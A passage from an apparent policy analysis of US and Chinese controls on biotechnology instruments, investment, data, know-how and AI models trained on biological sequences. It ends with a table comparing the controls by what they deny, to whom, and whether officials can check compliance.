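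The existing investment rules contain a telling detail about biological AI. They prohibit certain investments in AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations if the training data are mainly biological sequences. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of data units. For the larger version of Evo 2, that gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

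A Chinese model of the same size would therefore exceed the limit. A model trained on cytometry data would not count as one trained on sequences, whatever its size. The Treasury based its special limit for biological AI on the kind of data that the leading models use, which the instruments in 3A069 do not produce. The October proposal would replace the computing thresholds for AI with a broader ban on investing in developing "super intelligence". Investment in an ordinary biological model might then fall under the entry for computational tools instead.

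### Know-how: China's proposal

On October 16, 2026, six days before the Treasury's proposal, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. Five are in biomedicine, but none is a laboratory instrument.

Chinese companies would no longer be able to transfer ownership of their platforms for cell and gene therapy, or for drugs that use small interfering RNA to switch off chosen genes, to foreign buyers. A platform is the set of reusable methods behind a series of treatments. Companies could still license a platform or use it to serve foreign clients, as long as ownership stayed in China (National Law Review, 2026). They would also need a license to export some methods for discovering new targets for these treatments.

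The fifth entry is closer to the concern about weapons. It would ban exports of technology for gain-of-function work on pathogens, meaning genetic changes that give a microbe new or stronger abilities, and for directed serial passage, meaning growing a microbe in one host or culture after another so that it adapts. The exceptions for licensing and services would not apply. China's other biomedical entries look more like an effort to keep valuable businesses at home.

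Know-how is hard to replace because much of it is experience that nobody has written down. It is also hard to police, because a scientist can explain a method in a video call that no customs officer will see. The Chinese ministries expect exporters to decide for themselves whether the catalogue covers their technology. Much of the cost would fall on Chinese biotechnology companies and their investors, who often hope to sell the whole business to a foreign buyer.

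The AI part of the same Chinese proposal would require licenses to export the weights of very large models, a control that BIS formally dropped for American models the following month. One threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, about 45 times the number estimated for Evo 2, and today's biological models fall well below it. A biological model could still cross another threshold by ranking among the world's ten best on certain public tests.

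Neither China nor the United States had settled its rules by early December 2026. China stopped taking comments on November 15, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope as unsettled. Since October 16, however, China has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The American comment period was due to close on December 7, and the Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue final rules under the COINS Act. A press report of December 3 still treated both sets of restrictions as proposals.

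### The case for controlling instruments, and the case against

Instruments have practical advantages as a point of control. A cytometer crosses the border in a crate with a serial number on it, and customs officers can open the crate. Laboratories cannot copy a cytometer the way they copy a file. Cytek can tell its investors how many of its instruments are in use, but nobody could give a comparable figure for the copies of a popular dataset. Few companies make these machines, so BIS can explain a new requirement to most of the industry in a few meetings.

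These advantages explain why export officials like to control equipment. They are greatest when having the machine is evidence of what a laboratory intends to do. Large peptide synthesizers are imperfect evidence, since drug companies also use them, but they can at least make some of the toxins that governments fear.

A high-parameter cytometer does much worse on this test. BIS wrote that the information from these instruments has "a wide range of civil and commercial applications". The machine measures a soldier's blood the same way it measures a leukemia patient's, so an inspector learns almost nothing from finding one in a hospital.

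The cytometer's output is also easy to move. The imagined study of 100,000 soldiers, with 40 markers measured on a million cells from each, would produce 4 trillion values. At four bytes per value, that is 16 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. A hospital could keep its American cytometer at the location named in the license, pass every inspection, and still give the army a copy of the data, which is what BIS is worried about.

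Controlling the data directly would target the right thing, but officials cannot see data move. That is a reason to control instruments instead only if the target has access to so few machines that refusing a license would make a difference. If the target is a state that can use the machines in any of its hospitals, a refusal would probably matter only if supplier countries had adopted the control together before the machines spread.

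The table compares the seven controls. The judgments about replacement assume the target is a well-funded state program, except for pathogen data, where a small group is the more likely target.

| Control | What it denies | To whom | How easily replaced | Who bears most of the cost | Can officials check compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruments (3A069), in force | New cytometers and certain mass spectrometers | Most buyers in China and some other countries | Fairly easily, with machines already in the country or from other makers | Civilian laboratories and US manufacturers | Shipments, yes; use of the data, hardly |
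| Named users (Entity List), in force | Every item under the EAR, for the strictest listings | Listed bodies, such as the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Often, through unlisted partners | Exporters, who screen customers | Partly; sales through distributors are hard to follow |
| Peptide synthesizers (2B352), in force | Large automated synthesizers, without a license | Buyers outside the Australia Group | Less easily, because allies share the control; manual synthesis and Chinese machines remain | Manufacturers and buyers of the machines | Shipments, yes; what the machine makes, hardly |
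| Bulk data (Justice Department), in force | Large datasets about Americans, and related samples | Six countries, and people and companies tied to them | Easily for general research; not if the program needs data on Americans | US hospitals, drug developers and data companies | Through records and audits; nobody can recall a copy |
| Pathogen data levels, proposed | The riskiest new data | Anyone without approval | With difficulty, if few laboratories can produce the data | Infectious disease researchers | Through access records, until a copy leaks |
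| Investment (Treasury), proposed | American ownership stakes and joint ventures | Chinese biotechnology companies | Money, fairly easily; investors' expertise, less so | US investors and drug developers | Fairly well; stakes leave records |
| Know-how (China), proposed | Ownership of therapy platforms, and certain methods | Foreign buyers | Partly, through licensing; pathogen methods have no such exception | Chinese companies and their investors | Poorly; exporters classify their own technology |
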